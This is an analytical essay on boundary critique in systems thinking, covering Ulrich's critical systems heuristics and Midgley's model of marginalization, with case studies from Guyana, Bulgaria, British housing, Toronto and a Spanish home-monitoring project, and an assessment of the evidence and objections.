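The equality is also limited to criticism. Vega Romero objected that Ulrich lets the affected criticize the experts' plan but not create their own. This is true of the polemical argument, since a villager who exposes an omission has not designed a better farm. But it is less true of CSH as a whole, because the villagers can also answer all twelve boundary questions in the "ought" form and use the answers to start a plan.

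Pohl (2020), in *Emancipatory boundary critique*, a short guide that Ulrich reviewed, draws a stronger conclusion. Pohl argues that an expert is as much a lay person as anyone else about the assumptions underlying a solution, so the people who have to bear the consequences must decide on those assumptions. This conclusion doesn't follow from equality alone. If expertise gives nobody authority over a boundary, then the villagers, the taxpayers who fund the plan and the people downstream all have an equal claim to set it. To give the villagers the final say, Pohl must also assume that people should have more say in a decision the more they stand to suffer from it. That is plausible, but it is a principle of fairness, and people would still have to agree on who stands to suffer.

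### Two questions about a farming plan

Ulrich's 2005 examples concern a plan to introduce a new crop or farming method in the North Rupununi, a poor district in south-west Guyana. He imagines a villager who is unsure which local people will have the means and skills to adopt it, and who asks whether the plan won't therefore serve only those who do. The villager is using the question about beneficiaries, which Ulrich here calls the "client" question, to challenge the plan.

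An invented example shows what the question can reveal. Suppose the district has 100 households. The crop earns a household an extra 30 a month, but growing it requires a pump that costs 500, and only 20 households can afford one. Together they gain 600 a month. If they stop hiring their neighbours for the old harvest, the other 80 households might lose 2 a month each, or 160 in all. The district is still 440 a month better off, so the planner can truthfully say that average household income will rise by 4.40 a month, even though four households in five will be poorer.

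The villager does not know any of these figures when asking the question. What happens next depends on the planner's answer.

| The planner's answer | What the answer changes | A possible next question |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody can adopt the method | The planner has made a factual claim that people can check | How many households have 500 to spend on a pump? |
| Richer farmers will start and the others will follow | The general benefit now depends on a forecast | By when, and how will we know if it isn't happening? |
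| The plan is for commercial farmers | The planner has qualified the claim | Who speaks for everyone else? |
| The government will lend people the money | The plan itself is different | Who repays the loan if the crop fails? |
| Only an agronomist can judge the plan | Nothing, because the villager did not ask about agronomy | What in agronomy shows who ought to benefit? |

Ulrich's other villager asks about worldview. The planners count a new way of making a living as a benefit, but the villager wonders whether local people will want it, or will feel it is not part of their cultural heritage.

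The planner might answer that most people in a survey said they would like to grow the crop. The villager could then ask who took part and whether the survey offered them anything else, such as help with the crops they already grow. If the planner says that nobody has to join, the villager could ask whether those who refuse will keep the land and water they use now. A more candid planner might say that the local way of life keeps people poor and ought to change. The villagers can dispute that without knowing anything about seeds.

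The planner can question the villager too. Younger people may be eager for the new crop, and one villager worried about heritage may not speak for them. The villager only asked a question, so a survey that included younger people could answer it without proving anybody wrong.

### A claim can be incomplete and still be true

A successful challenge in these exchanges shows only that the planner claimed too much. It doesn't show that the crop will fail, and the forecast of average income could be exactly right. The planner could concede that only 20 households will benefit directly and still recommend the plan because 20 is better than none.

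Ulrich could accept all this, since he uses the argument only to criticize claims. Showing that a claim is incomplete can still matter a good deal. A minister ready to approve a plan because "the district will be better off" may hesitate after hearing that 80 households will be worse off.

Flood and Jackson overstate the result when they write that the argument shifts the burden of proof and leaves planners "floundering to prove the superiority of their boundary judgments". Nobody, including the critic, can prove the superiority of a boundary in that sense. If failing to prove it defeated a plan, it would also defeat the critic's alternative and the decision to leave the farms as they are. It is more reasonable to ask the planner to state the boundary and give a reason for it that the others at the meeting can assess.

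The argument is also too easy to start, since every claim leaves something out. The client question is a strong challenge because the answer could change what people think of the plan. A villager could also point out that the plan ignores the colour of the pumps, but that omission probably wouldn't change anyone's opinion of it.

### When the boundary depends on facts

Suppose another villager asks the planner to consider the fish in a nearby river. Whether the fish belong in the assessment depends partly on whether people care about them, which no expert can decide on people's behalf. But it also depends on whether anything washes off the fields into the river, and a hydrologist probably knows more about that than anyone else at the meeting. If nothing reaches the river, the villager's alternative boundary makes no difference.

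The premise that expertise cannot justify boundary judgments is too strong. Expertise alone cannot justify them, but it can sometimes show that a wider boundary would add nothing relevant, or that a narrow one omits something serious. The premise is harder to defend under Ulrich's broader definition, which counts every failure of argument as a boundary judgment, because experts can correct some of those failures. It works better if "boundary judgment" refers only to choices about what matters.

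Ulrich and Reynolds partly concede the point. They write that clarifying consequences may require careful inquiry, sometimes with professional support, but that common knowledge is often enough. For example, someone who knows a little about fuel and the climate may already want a different measure of success for traffic policy.

Another reply is that the villager doesn't need to know where the water goes, because asking about the fish gives the planner a reason to find out. The difficulty comes when the planner returns and says the river is safe. *Professional Expertise, Scientific Knowledge, Citizens' Insights and Non-Knowledge* (Krick, 2025) discusses this as the "novice-expert problem", in which people who need an expert's advice usually cannot judge whether it is true. They rely on signs such as the expert's qualifications, track record and employer, all of which favour the planner in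 our example.

Villagers may also have relevant knowledge. Someone who has farmed beside the river for thirty years may know which fields flood and where the water goes, even if no map shows it. Krick argues that experience of this kind can count as expertise if it is relevant, is not common knowledge, and comes from people with some special competence and a degree of impartiality. Impartiality is the hardest condition for residents to meet, because they are personally affected. Krick suggests gathering and balancing the views of people in different positions, so that their biases partly cancel out.

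This puts the villager in a different position from the one Ulrich describes. The villager can ask "Have you thought about the river?" without evidence, but "The lower fields flood every May" is a much more useful remark and a factual claim, so the planner is entitled to ask for evidence. A critic who has such knowledge should usually accept the need to support it, since calling it merely subjective would make it easier to dismiss.

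### Nobody may have to answer

The planner can also thank the villager for the question and move on without answering it. Ulrich saw this danger and didn't want boundary critique to rely only on the goodwill of those in control, so he stressed that the people affected can take their concerns to a wider public.

An audience helps. If 200 people see a planner refuse to say who will benefit, some will draw their own conclusions, and a journalist may repeat the question. But the argument shows listeners only that the planner has not answered. It works best where the planner needs the listeners' approval, and poorly where the decision has already been made in the capital or nobody dares to ask.

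Even well-connected people can be refused. The original Lambeth study involved a chief superintendent of police, but the Inner London Education Authority refused to let the researchers talk with schoolchildren about knives. They had to use less direct ways to find out what the children thought.

Vega Romero argues that Ulrich neglects how power shapes what people accept as knowledge. If a ministry has spent years training everyone to judge farms by output per hectare, the villagers may judge them that way too and never think to ask the client question. The checklist partly addresses this problem because it prompts people to ask about beneficiaries and worldviews even if those questions hadn't occurred to them. But somebody still has to give them the checklist, and somebody with power over the planner may have to insist on an answer.

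### The same argument in stronger hands

Ulrich says that everyone can question boundary judgments "with equal right", and that includes the company that sells the new crop's pesticide. Suppose a regulator finds that the pesticide kills fish at the recommended dose and proposes a ban. The company asks whether the regulator considered farmers who would lose part of their harvest, why it tested these species and not others, and who decided what counts as harm. These are fair boundary questions. But if merely offering an alternative shifts the burden of proof, the company has shifted it to the regulator just by asking them.

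Companies have had good reasons to want such a tool. In an internal document from 1969, the American tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote, "Doubt is our product." The company wanted to compete with what the public had come to believe about smoking and health. It did not have to prove that cigarettes were safe, because it could gain if people just thought the question was still open.

One way the regulator can defend itself is by stating its boundary before anyone asks. It could say that the pesticide killed two named species at the recommended dose, and that the regulator has not counted farmers' losses. The company can still argue that these losses should count, but it cannot claim to have exposed a hidden assumption. However, the company's lawyers can use a careful list of omissions as a starting point for their challenge. The regulator should therefore also explain why it thinks the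 omissions would not change its decision, or what evidence would change it.

The limits on the villagers' argument also help the regulator. Showing that a finding is incomplete doesn't show that it is false. Whether the pesticide kills fish is a causal question, and an openly subjective suggestion is not evidence for either answer. The tobacco industry's central dispute was also about a causal question, whether smoking causes disease, so the industry needed evidence and not just another point of view. This defence depends on keeping errors of fact separate from choices about what matters, which is another reason to reject Ulrich's wider definition.

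The regulator can also question the company in return. The company claims that the pesticide should stay on sale, and this claim, like a decision to delay, has its own beneficiaries, measure of success and people left out. If the regulator delays the ban for a year to study three more species, the company sells its product for another year and the people who live by fishing bear the harm.

Ulrich recommends the challenge for situations in which unequal status, skills or power would otherwise distort the discussion. That is a good moral reason to help villagers use it, but no step in the argument depends on who is speaking. The regulator would be unwise to ignore a company's question because of its motive, since the ban might really ruin some farmers. It has to consider whether the answer could change the decision.

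A company can also pay people to keep writing questions, while the villager may get only one turn to speak at a meeting. A regulator could reduce this advantage by setting a closing date for questions, asking each challenger to explain how an answer might affect the decision, and paying for the villagers to get their own advice.

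## Why do some people and issues stay at the margin?

Paying for the villagers' advice would give them a better chance of being heard at one meeting. But the next plan may leave out the same households, even with a different planner and crop. Ulrich's questions can reveal the omission each time without explaining why it recurs.

Gerald Midgley took up this problem in the 1980s. He recalls in *Systems Thinking for Community Involvement in Policy Analysis* that many conflicts settle down and continue for years or even generations, although people tend to assume that conflicts end. He wanted to know what keeps these conflicts going.

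### From two boundaries to a ritual

Midgley's main example is unemployment. The owners of a firm want to pay their employees a decent wage, but think that the town's unemployed people are none of the firm's business. Local activists think the firm should help to deal with unemployment. Midgley calls the owners' narrower boundary the primary boundary and the activists' wider one the secondary boundary.

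A marginal person or issue is inside one group's boundary and outside another's, as the unemployed are here. A harm from an AI system would be marginal if it worried outsiders but not the developer. Someone whom neither group has thought about is not marginal in this sense, however badly off they may be.

Each boundary has an ethic, meaning the values people act on when they use it. The owners want to keep the firm in business and preserve its jobs, while the activists want everyone in the town to have a chance of work. These ethics conflict because a firm that took responsibility for the whole town might lose business to one that didn't.

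People stabilize the conflict by treating whatever is in the margin as either profane or sacred. Profane status justifies the narrow boundary. For example, if people see the unemployed as scroungers who waste taxpayers' money, the owners can ignore them with a clear conscience. Sacred status justifies the wide boundary, as when people see the unemployed as the vanguard of a new political movement that everyone ought to notice. People rarely agree on which status is right, but one usually dominates.

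Ritual then expresses and reinforces the dominant status. Midgley defines ritual as behaviour with stereotyped elements that symbolize wider social concerns. His example is "signing on". While unemployed for three years in the early 1980s, he had to sign a register every week to declare that he was available for work. The signature gave officials information they needed, but Midgley also calls the procedure "an exercise in ritual humiliation". In his early twenties he had handed out leaflets for a political party outside employment exchanges, and he later decided that he had been making the unemployed sacred. This brought them no closer to having jobs, because sacred people are still in the margin.

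The model's diagram shows a small oval inside a larger one, with the margin as the ring between them. A peak rising from each oval represents its ethic, and an explosion between the peaks represents their conflict. The margin is labelled sacred or profane, and ritual appears across the top.

The words "sacred" and "profane" come from the British anthropologist Mary Douglas, whose *Purity and Danger* (1966) examined how societies treat things that don't fit their categories. For example, she argued that biblical law forbids certain meats because the animals don't fit its categories of beast, bird and fish. Midgley's doctoral thesis, *Unity and Pluralism* (1992), gave the words a wider meaning than the religious one. He used them instead of "valued" and "devalued" because he wanted stronger language to convey how urgent the resulting problems can be.

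The thesis applies the same reasoning to the natural world, as the table shows.

| | Unemployment | The natural world |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow boundary | The firm and its employees | The human species |
| Wide boundary | The firm and its local community | The planet |
| In the margin | People without jobs | Everything that isn't human |
| Profane status | Scroungers | A wilderness to tame or a resource to use up |
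| Sacred status | The vanguard of a political movement | Land and animals to revere |
| Ritual | Signing on | Bullfights, circuses, expeditions to "conquer" mountains |

### Why doesn't somebody just include them?

Midgley thinks the unemployed stay at the margin because Western societies hold two ideals that conflict over how to treat them. Liberals regard all citizens as equal, whereas capitalism limits a firm's responsibility to its own employees. Firms could not compete if they had to provide for everybody in town, but nobody could take equal citizenship seriously if society let people without jobs starve. A society can keep both ideals by neither fully including nor fully excluding the unemployed.

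This shows that the arrangement is convenient, but not how it comes about. Charlton similarly complained in 1993 that the theory lacked a social mechanism. He suggested borrowing one from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that an institution such as the law responds only to arguments put in its own terms. Midgley accepted that a sociological theory might help explain why local successes rarely spread, but for the time being he preferred to let people try several theories alongside his own.

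His claim about the two ideals is also too strong. Firms could still compete if a government used taxes to pay a decent income to everyone without a job and required no weekly signature.

### Housing for older people

In *The theory and practice of boundary critique*, Midgley, Munlo and Brown (1998) applied the theory to British housing services for older people. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a charity, funded eighteen months of work to learn how planners could use the information that officials collect when they assess each older person's needs. According to Midgley's longer account, the team planned to find out what was going wrong in two areas, then design better ways of providing the information.

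The team interviewed 131 people. Each interviewee suggested others, including people who might disagree with them or whom their work affected, and the team stopped when no new names came up. After about twenty interviews, the team realized that better information alone could make things worse, because assessors didn't record needs that the available money could not meet. Suppose 100 people need a ground-floor flat and the council can afford 60. If assessors record only those 60, the council appears to have met every need, and planners have no reason to ask for more money. Legislation prevented the team from changing this practice. The team and its advisers therefore agreed to look for improvements in assessment and planning as well as in information.

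The agencies in one area dropped out after staff changes. In the other, managers from the housing and social services departments insisted that nobody else attend the workshop on the team's findings. The team accepted this, but one of its members argued on behalf of those who were absent.

The next workshops brought in more people. Older people met separately from managers and front-line staff, so that they could work out their views without professionals listening. Carers and community groups had their own workshop. Each group imagined that all housing for older people had vanished overnight, along with the agencies that ran it, and described the best replacement that agencies could keep running. The team expected the groups to disagree seriously but found only a handful of differences, none of them large. A group of managers settled these and designed an organisation to provide the service,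 checking it against the combined list of what people wanted.

Ormerod objected in 1999 that older people should have taken part in this last stage, since the sensitive findings were no longer a reason to keep them out. Midgley replied that the team had already agreed the arrangement with the managers, and that the managers took great care to follow the list. That may well be true, but the older people still had to rely on the managers' good faith.

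The theory clearly helped the researchers notice whom they were about to leave out, but there is less evidence that it explains why older people's needs had gone missing. Some professionals did resist hearing clients' views, as we would expect if they regarded the clients as profane. But the model starts with a conflict of ethics, and these groups wanted much the same service. A recording rule and a shortage of money could have kept unmet needs out of the figures, whatever anyone thought of older people. Midgley could reply that the rule itself shows how little society values them. He could test this by checking whether assessors also ignore the unmet needs of people the public regards more highly.

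### Bulgaria's ban on face veils

In 2016, Bulgaria banned people from covering the mouth, ears and forehead. At the time, the only people who regularly did so were a small minority of Muslim women. *The rules we live by* draws on 35 discussions with Muslims in Bulgaria in 2018 and sorts what they said into four views.

| View | Position on the ban | Main concern | Attitude to the women who wear veils |
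|---|---|---|---|
| Securitist | For | National identity and security | Blames Roma converts to Islam and foreign Muslim countries |
| Paternalist | For | Women's freedom | Sees them as victims with little will of their own |
| Anti-securitist | Against | Citizens' freedoms, and the state's duty to provide services | Blames politicians, but sometimes also blames veiled Roma women |
| Humanist | Against | Freedom to express a peaceful faith | Sees them as admirable or as ordinary citizens |

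The author concludes that profane status varies in degree and form, and explains the forms using Douglas's later work on witches and lepers. Communities blamed witches for misfortune but treated lepers as victims and sent them to live on charity in closed colonies. The securitists treat veiled Roma women rather like witches, while the paternalists treat veiled women rather like lepers. Neither view takes much account of what the women want.

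People can also oppose an exclusion and still look down on those it excludes. Some anti-securitists complained that veiled Roma women were illiterate, took Saudi money and wore the veil for the wrong reasons. This is hard to show in a diagram with two ovals, where the people who draw the wide boundary are expected to side with whoever is in the margin.

All the veiled women in the discussions held the humanist view. Some humanists admired women who wear the veil, which is close to making them sacred, but others saw them as normal citizens. Someone whom everybody regarded as normal would no longer be marginal, and this may be better to hope for than sacred status.

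The paper's boldest claim is that the law created this pattern. Politicians and the media had not discussed the veil before 2016, so the author describes its earlier legal status as "invisible". The United Patriots, a nationalist party that had itself been marginal, then campaigned against veiled Roma women and gained votes. The law made the women's profane status official, because the state could now fine them.

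The discussions cannot establish this claim because they were held two years after the ban, with none from before it for comparison. The law's effects are also hard to separate from the campaign's. Several participants traced the hostility to centuries of Ottoman rule, which suggests that politicians gave an old resentment a new target. The paper acknowledges that a longer field trip might have turned up other views. Every participant was Muslim, so the securitists and paternalists among them may not resemble the party's voters.

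A comparison within the Roma communities is more persuasive. Evangelical preachers had arrived about ten years before the conversions to Islam, and foreign religious organisations had built churches, but neither group attracted similar blame. In one village, Muslim builders were working on an evangelical church. Foreign missionaries and new converts were therefore not enough to cause the hostility, though the comparison cannot show whether people objected to the veil or to Islam in general.

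### Groups whose concerns overlap

Two boundaries sometimes overlap without either fitting inside the other. For example, a health service and a social services department may both provide equipment for disabled people, but each also does work that doesn't concern the other. Midgley represents such cases with two overlapping ovals, an idea that the systems theorist Maurice Yolles also developed. Each group tends to treat its own concerns as sacred and the other's as profane.

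Suppose a hospital wants a patient to go home on Friday, but the council wants to check first whether the house needs a ramp. The nurses may come to see the council as obstructive, and the council may see the hospital as reckless, even though both want the patient to be safe. The more powerful group may then set the agenda or ignore the other, and the weaker group may respond with sabotage.

Midgley and Pinzón (2011), in *Boundary critique and its implications for conflict prevention*, consider how to defuse a conflict before it becomes entrenched. Their model, which they first developed for mediators, explains how people come to interpret a common concern in different ways. They suggest helping the two sides understand each other or reframing the concern. The hospital and the council, for instance, could ask what the patient needs to live safely at home, instead of arguing about Friday.

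Midgley and Pinzón also think models of this kind can help people recognize and counter the conditions in which a minority becomes a victim. That is harder when somebody gains from the conflict. The hospital and the council both lose by quarrelling, but the United Patriots won votes from their conflict, so they had little reason to look for a kinder way to frame the issue.

### Ulrich's questions and Midgley's explanation

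Suppose the firm's owners claim that a new factory will be good for the town. Ulrich's witness question would show that nobody had spoken for the unemployed, and the owners might respond by inviting one unemployed person to their meetings. If Midgley is right, the invitation may change very little, because people who think of the unemployed as scroungers won't listen. Somebody would also have to deal with that attitude or work around it, as the housing team did by giving older people their own workshop.

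The two approaches are compatible. Midgley, who favours mixing methods from different schools, used a version of Ulrich's questions in the housing workshops.

Midgley disagrees with Ulrich about consent. Ulrich wanted a boundary to be acceptable, in principle, to everyone concerned. Midgley points out that a varied group can agree on a boundary because they all share a blind spot, such as ignoring the natural world, so the practitioner may need to bring in an outsider. Ulrich's framework partly covers this case, since a witness can speak for nature, but if the people choosing the witness share the blind spot, they may not see the need for one.

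In *Stretching the Concept of Boundary in Boundary Critique*, Velez-Castiblanco observes that Ulrich ties boundaries to stakeholders and Midgley to values. He objects that both treat a boundary as fixed once people have analysed it, although it can shift with every conversation. This is a fair criticism of the diagram, and the veil's rapid change of status in Bulgaria supports it. Midgley himself warned in 1992 that the diagram simplified something that keeps changing.

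We can explain why an exclusion lasts without knowing whether it is fair. Most people disapprove of thieves, and criminal trials involve a lot of ritual, so the model would apply to the exclusion of thieves in much the same way as to that of the unemployed. To argue that only one of these exclusions is justified, we need the kind of reasons that would answer Ulrich's "ought" questions.

Explaining why people and issues stay at the margin does not provide a remedy. After Midgley presented the model at a conference, a woman from Israel said it explained the conflict between Israelis and Palestinians and asked what he would do about it. He answered that some problems are easier to diagnose than to solve.

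### What evidence could refute the model?

The diagnosis may be too easy to make, because the model fits whether people despise what is in the margin or revere it. Midgley admitted in his thesis that we cannot predict which status to expect from the two boundaries alone, and that we also need to know the history of the situation and its links with other situations. He added that where nobody sees a moral issue, people might still unconsciously treat things as sacred or profane. With that addition, even finding no strong feelings at all would not count against the model.

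Haydon Bridge may be an example of an administrative rule alone keeping an issue at the margin. The rule kept the shopkeepers' trade out of the road appraisal, and there is no sign that anyone looked down on them.

Ritual is another weak point, because it is so easy to find. In *The Systemic Intervention Approach*, Midgley discusses a food company in the Niger Delta that dumped animal carcasses near people's homes. He suggests that the dumping was a kind of ritual that symbolized the dominance of the company's interests. He also counts the health inspectors' fines as a ritual that upheld the sacred status of public health. If both count, almost any regular behaviour seems to qualify.

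Midgley's team judged that the managers in this case didn't know what else to do about the problem, and had not denied it. An official then suggested turning the waste into gas to run a generator, and the company invested in the idea. The dumping had apparently continued because the managers had no solution, which is a simpler explanation than the model's.

Midgley might answer that he cares less about explaining society than about helping people to change it. He once taught the model to nursing students, who surprised him by applying it to hospital disciplines, relations between men and women, and the treatment of people with dementia. The model is evidently a good way to start a discussion, but we would also expect students to find examples everywhere if it could fit anything.

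To test the model, researchers could state before studying a conflict which behaviour they counted as ritual and which status they expected to dominate. They could then give transcripts to readers who knew nothing about the prediction, and ask them to judge whether the speakers valued or despised whoever was in the margin. If the readers usually found contempt where the wide boundary was adopted, or no strong feelings at all, the results would count against the model.

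Changing a ritual would provide another test. Suppose some towns let unemployed people confirm by text message that they are looking for work, while others still make them sign in person, with the same payments and conditions everywhere. If signing in person reinforces the low status of the unemployed, attitudes towards them should improve more in the towns that use text messages. If there is no difference after several years, signing in person probably doesn't reinforce their low status.

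Researchers could also remove a rival cause, such as the shortage of money in the housing example. If the council funded all 100 flats and assessors then recorded everybody's needs, even though opinions of older people had not changed, the shortage would explain the earlier omission better than profane status does.

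## What has boundary critique achieved in practice?

Researchers could refute Midgley's model by showing that one of its predictions is wrong, but Ulrich's twelve questions make no predictions, so we have to judge them by what happens when people use them. For example, a planner might add somebody to a list of beneficiaries, or a ministry might drop a plan. Who reports the result also matters, because someone who has spent years promoting a method may overstate what it achieved.

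### Criticism from outside

Ulrich's 1983 book includes two case studies. Elstob identifies them as Stafford Beer's Project Cybersyn, which ran in Chile from 1971 to 1973, and a 1976 plan for health services around Puget Sound, in the north-western United States. Salvador Allende's government was taking over Chile's most important industries and found them hard to manage. According to The MIT Press Reader's *Project Cybersyn*, members of the government thought computers and cybernetics, the study of control and communication, might help.

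In both cases, Ulrich used an ideal map and an actual map, as Reynolds later did in Botswana. But Cybersyn had ended ten years before the book appeared, so the critique could not have changed it. Ulrich also chose the cases, drew the maps and judged the results. Later planners could take at most a warning from these cases. In 2001 Ulrich cited the book for one such warning, that people often treat the design of a social system as mere "tool design" and expect better technology to solve practical problems.

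McCord and Becker (2019), in *Sidewalk and Toronto*, criticized a project that was still under way. Sidewalk Labs, owned by Google's parent company, was planning a neighbourhood full of sensors on 12 acres of Toronto's waterfront, in partnership with a public agency. McCord and Becker read official documents and press articles and attended several planning sessions. For each boundary question, they set out the official answer beside the criticisms they thought relevant.

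Their best example is housing. The developers promised that 40 per cent of the homes would be affordable, half for people on low incomes and half for "middle income" residents. The developers used the city's definition, under which a home is affordable if it costs less than the market rate. Housing advocates usually define a home as affordable if the rent is no more than 30 per cent of the tenant's income.

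In an invented example where the market rent is 2,500 a month, a flat at 2,000 is affordable by the city's definition. A household earning 4,000 a month would spend half its income on that flat, and by the advocates' definition could afford only 1,200. McCord and Becker conclude that the choice of measure changed who the beneficiaries were.

McCord and Becker took much of this criticism from people who were already making it. The developers had raised the affordable share to 40 per cent after a report by the project's own fellows and complaints from ACORN, a community organisation. After critics asked who would own the neighbourhood's data, the developers also proposed an independent trust to govern it. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner, then resigned from an advisory panel because the plan didn't require companies to anonymize data when they collected it. McCord and Becker thought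 the deeper question was who would control the trust, but the activist Bianca Wylie was also asking about control. The boundary questions helped McCord and Becker connect these complaints, but they don't report that their analysis changed the plan.

McCord and Becker also concluded that the planning process "represents publics without including them". Hundreds of people came to Sidewalk Labs' meetings, but McCord and Becker argue that the organisers set the topics and made the final decisions. They also wished a wider range of people had helped with their own analysis. Sidewalk Labs abandoned the project in May 2020, citing economic uncertainty.

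### Teaching the questions in Guyana

ECOSENSUS, an 18-month project in Guyana's North Rupununi district, tried to give the boundary questions to people who might need them. The Makushi, an indigenous people, live there under pressure from the government and companies that want more of the area's timber, gold and fish. Ulrich and Reynolds both worked on the project, which mainly aimed to develop software for people in distant places to discuss maps and land use. The team built templates for the boundary questions into the software.

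When the team first tested the questions, participants understood them very differently. They did better once they had a purpose, such as describing the future they wanted for the wetlands. Eighteen people then tried the questions on current land-use plans. One thought that a villager who needed money to send children to school should be able to use the area's natural resources. Another wanted the researchers to be the client, because they supplied information to everyone else. A third thought the district development board should be the decision-maker.

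These answers show that people could use the questions to express different views, but they don't show that any planner acted on those views. Ulrich and Reynolds thought the questions had shifted attention in the project from technical matters towards whose concerns the maps should reflect. They also admitted that they had involved the Makushi participants less than they had hoped. The project ended before the team finished an accompanying online course.

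The researchers had worked towards software goals set for their sponsor without first finding out what the intended users needed. They had therefore largely settled the project's purpose before asking any Makushi participant what it should be.

### Planning a university's information systems

At Javeriana University in Bogotá, José-Rodrigo Córdoba used boundary critique to help staff and students say what they needed from new information systems. Participants first described their concerns, then considered possible improvements, some of which might not need a computer. At both stages, facilitators asked who or what else should be included. The university's finances and powers limited the options, but the facilitators acknowledged these limits openly.

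Córdoba judged that the approach raised issues that traditional planning methods miss. *Addressing Organisational and Societal Concerns* (Córdoba-Pachón and Midgley, 2003) similarly argues that it identified concerns that planners often exclude. To be sure of this, we would need to know what a traditional exercise at the same university would have found. The project also drew on autopoiesis, a theory of how living things produce and maintain themselves, so boundary critique may not account for all of the results.

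Ulrich thought the project came close to what he intended, but wanted a third stage in which people would question the proposed improvements. If everybody agreed that the library needed more computers, for example, they would then have to explain what information the computers should provide and whose idea of a better library this was. Ulrich also objected to the idea that boundary critique always pushes boundaries outwards.

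The work raised a question about the practitioner's own ethics, because a facilitator who keeps asking who else to include still decides when to stop asking. Córdoba-Pachón and Midgley took up this question only after the project was over, drawing on Michel Foucault's writing on power and ethics.

### Microphones in older people's homes

Requirements engineering is the stage of a software project when developers work out what a system must do and for whom. Duboc, McCord and colleagues (2019), in *Critical Requirements Engineering in Practice*, added Ulrich's questions to this stage of HomeSound, a Spanish project to help frail older people living at home. The system would use microphones to detect unusual sounds that might mean an accident or a change in routine.

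A requirements engineer new to CSH worked with two researchers who knew it well. The engineer drew an ideal map, all three criticized it, and they used the criticism to decide whom to consult next. They repeated this until they had six maps.

| Map | What the team drew on | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The engineer's memory of talks with developers, charities, families and carers | Older people are the main beneficiaries; success includes more years living alone at home, and fewer distress calls serve as a guarantor |
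| 2 | Notes from earlier meetings and interviews | Families become beneficiaries, and their peace of mind becomes a purpose |
| 3 | Interviews with a social worker and a psychologist | The system offers security, not independence; fewer calls become a false guarantor; carers' anxiety and social support become measures |
| 4 | An interview with a philosopher who studies technology | Autonomy becomes a main aim; the public become desirable experts, and institutions that want the data become undesirable ones |
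| 5 | An interview with a security specialist | The risks of having microphones in a home enter the map, along with regular security audits |
| 6 | A standard requirements template, called Volere | Keeping people at home for longer and saving public money become "unrealistic aims" |

The third and fourth maps matter most. The team had begun with a device meant to make people more independent, and came to see that a badly designed one could make them less independent. If a microphone triggers a call for help, the person in the house may lose the right to decide when to ask for it. Families might also visit less because they trust the device. Duboc and colleagues report that the developers had not questioned these assumptions before.

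The account explains why each interview took place. The team interviewed the social worker and the psychologist because of doubts about the measures of success. After the fourth map, the researchers realized that they had paid more attention to how people would perceive the system than to its security, so they found a security specialist. These reasons make it more likely that the questions contributed something, although a sensible team might have interviewed the same people without them.

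Duboc and colleagues compared their results with a sample specification supplied with the Volere template, and found that the sample focused more on features than on values. They conceded that comparing a real project with a teaching example wasn't fair. A fairer test would give two teams the same notes and let each conduct four interviews, but give only one team Ulrich's questions. Older people would then mark the requirements that mattered to them, without knowing which team had written which list.

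Older people were the main beneficiaries on all six maps, but other people had spoken for them, and none of the maps included their own views. The team was starting to gather these views when it published.

### The wider record

Hutcheson and colleagues reviewed 77 journal papers on CSH, on subjects ranging from Iranian banking to the conservation of modern art. Only 12 of the papers described themselves as action research, in which researchers try to improve a situation while they study it. The work in the other papers could also have led to changes, but many of them used the CSH questions to analyse a situation or to discuss the method.

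The reviewers thought perhaps the most effective application was a project against violence in Colombian schools. Over several years, researchers used CSH with other methods, and members of a marginalized community helped design the programme. It has affected more than a million people, but that figure doesn't measure how much violence the programme prevented or separate the effect of CSH from that of the other methods or the community's help.

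In South Africa, Luckett used CSH to study policies for checking the quality of higher education. The findings influenced the final policy, which is a more definite result than in most of the cases here. But Luckett was cautious about how far the framework had dealt with power and control, because the politics of a young democracy so strongly influenced the policy.

Hutcheson and colleagues also concede that CSH alone may not uncover causes. A study of small beef farms in Indonesia therefore combined it with soft systems methodology and causal loop diagrams. Goede and Goede's 2025 proposal to add feedback loops to CSH addresses the same weakness.

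### What users found hard

The most common difficulty in these accounts is vocabulary, and practitioners usually deal with it by rewording the questions. In Guyana, the team replaced Ulrich's wording with questions such as "Whom do we want to serve?" and prompts such as "those able to stop us". Many participants spoke English as a second language and were more used to talking and drawing than to writing, and the team wanted terms that would help them relate the questions to their own experience. But "we" suits people making a plan better than people trying to resist one, so rewording the questions can also change whom they help.

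In Guyana, participants found it easiest to start with questions about what ought to happen, even though these ask people to commit themselves. Questions about legitimacy were harder, both for the participants and for the researchers, who had few chances to find out how their own project affected outsiders.

Time was a problem too. Duboc and colleagues argue that engineers can adopt CSH quickly, without much study of social theory. But their engineer had two mentors and still had not reached the older people after six maps. In Guyana, the team underestimated how much staff time, local help and internet access it would need. A team short of time may well leave the affected until last, because they are often the hardest to reach.

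### How strong is the evidence?

The people who reported these results had mostly designed, taught or chosen the method. Ulrich judged his own case studies, and the project teams judged their own work in Guyana, Bogotá and Spain. Hutcheson and colleagues are reviewers, but they have also applied CSH to farming in Scotland. Many of these writers are candid, and Ulrich and Reynolds list the faults of their project under the four headings of CSH. This makes their accounts more believable, but an outsider might still have judged the successes differently.

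We can fairly conclude that the questions help some teams notice things they had missed. HomeSound provides the best evidence, because its team recorded what it believed at each stage and why it changed its mind. The work in Guyana suggests that people new to the questions can use them if they have a clear purpose for answering.

We have much less reason to believe that boundary critique leads to better decisions or gives the people affected more power. Luckett's study influenced a policy, and managers in the British housing project designed a service around what older people had asked for. But we can't tell from either result what would have happened without Ulrich's questions.

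Ulrich could reply that CSH aims to improve understanding and leaves decisions to democratic institutions. By that standard, several of these projects succeeded. But people facing rents they can't pay also need the decision to change. In Toronto, ACORN's public criticism helped raise the share of affordable housing. The boundary questions might have helped ACORN choose its next demand, such as rents tied to income, but it would still have needed a way to make the developers agree.

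## Which objections to boundary critique hold?

The Toronto developers had partnered with a public agency, so they had some reason to care how ACORN's complaints made them look. People with power over others often have no such reason, and several critics think boundary critique fails in such cases.

### When nobody has to listen

In his 1983 book, Ulrich imagined local residents challenging the experts who want to build a nuclear power station near their homes. Midgley points out that the scene takes place at a planning inquiry, where somebody will rule on the proposal, so the experts have to avoid looking dogmatic. Without the inquiry, the residents could expose boundary judgments and nobody would have to reply.

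Midgley concludes that CSH cannot deal with coercion, because coercion usually involves closing off debate. People in charge may refuse to talk, get rid of whoever challenges them, or always find a reason why the criticism misses the point. Exposing their boundary judgments to an audience may not help either. Midgley cites Ivanov (1991), who doubts in *Some summary reflections, doubts, and hopes through critical thinking critically considered* that such exposure will necessarily embarrass them.

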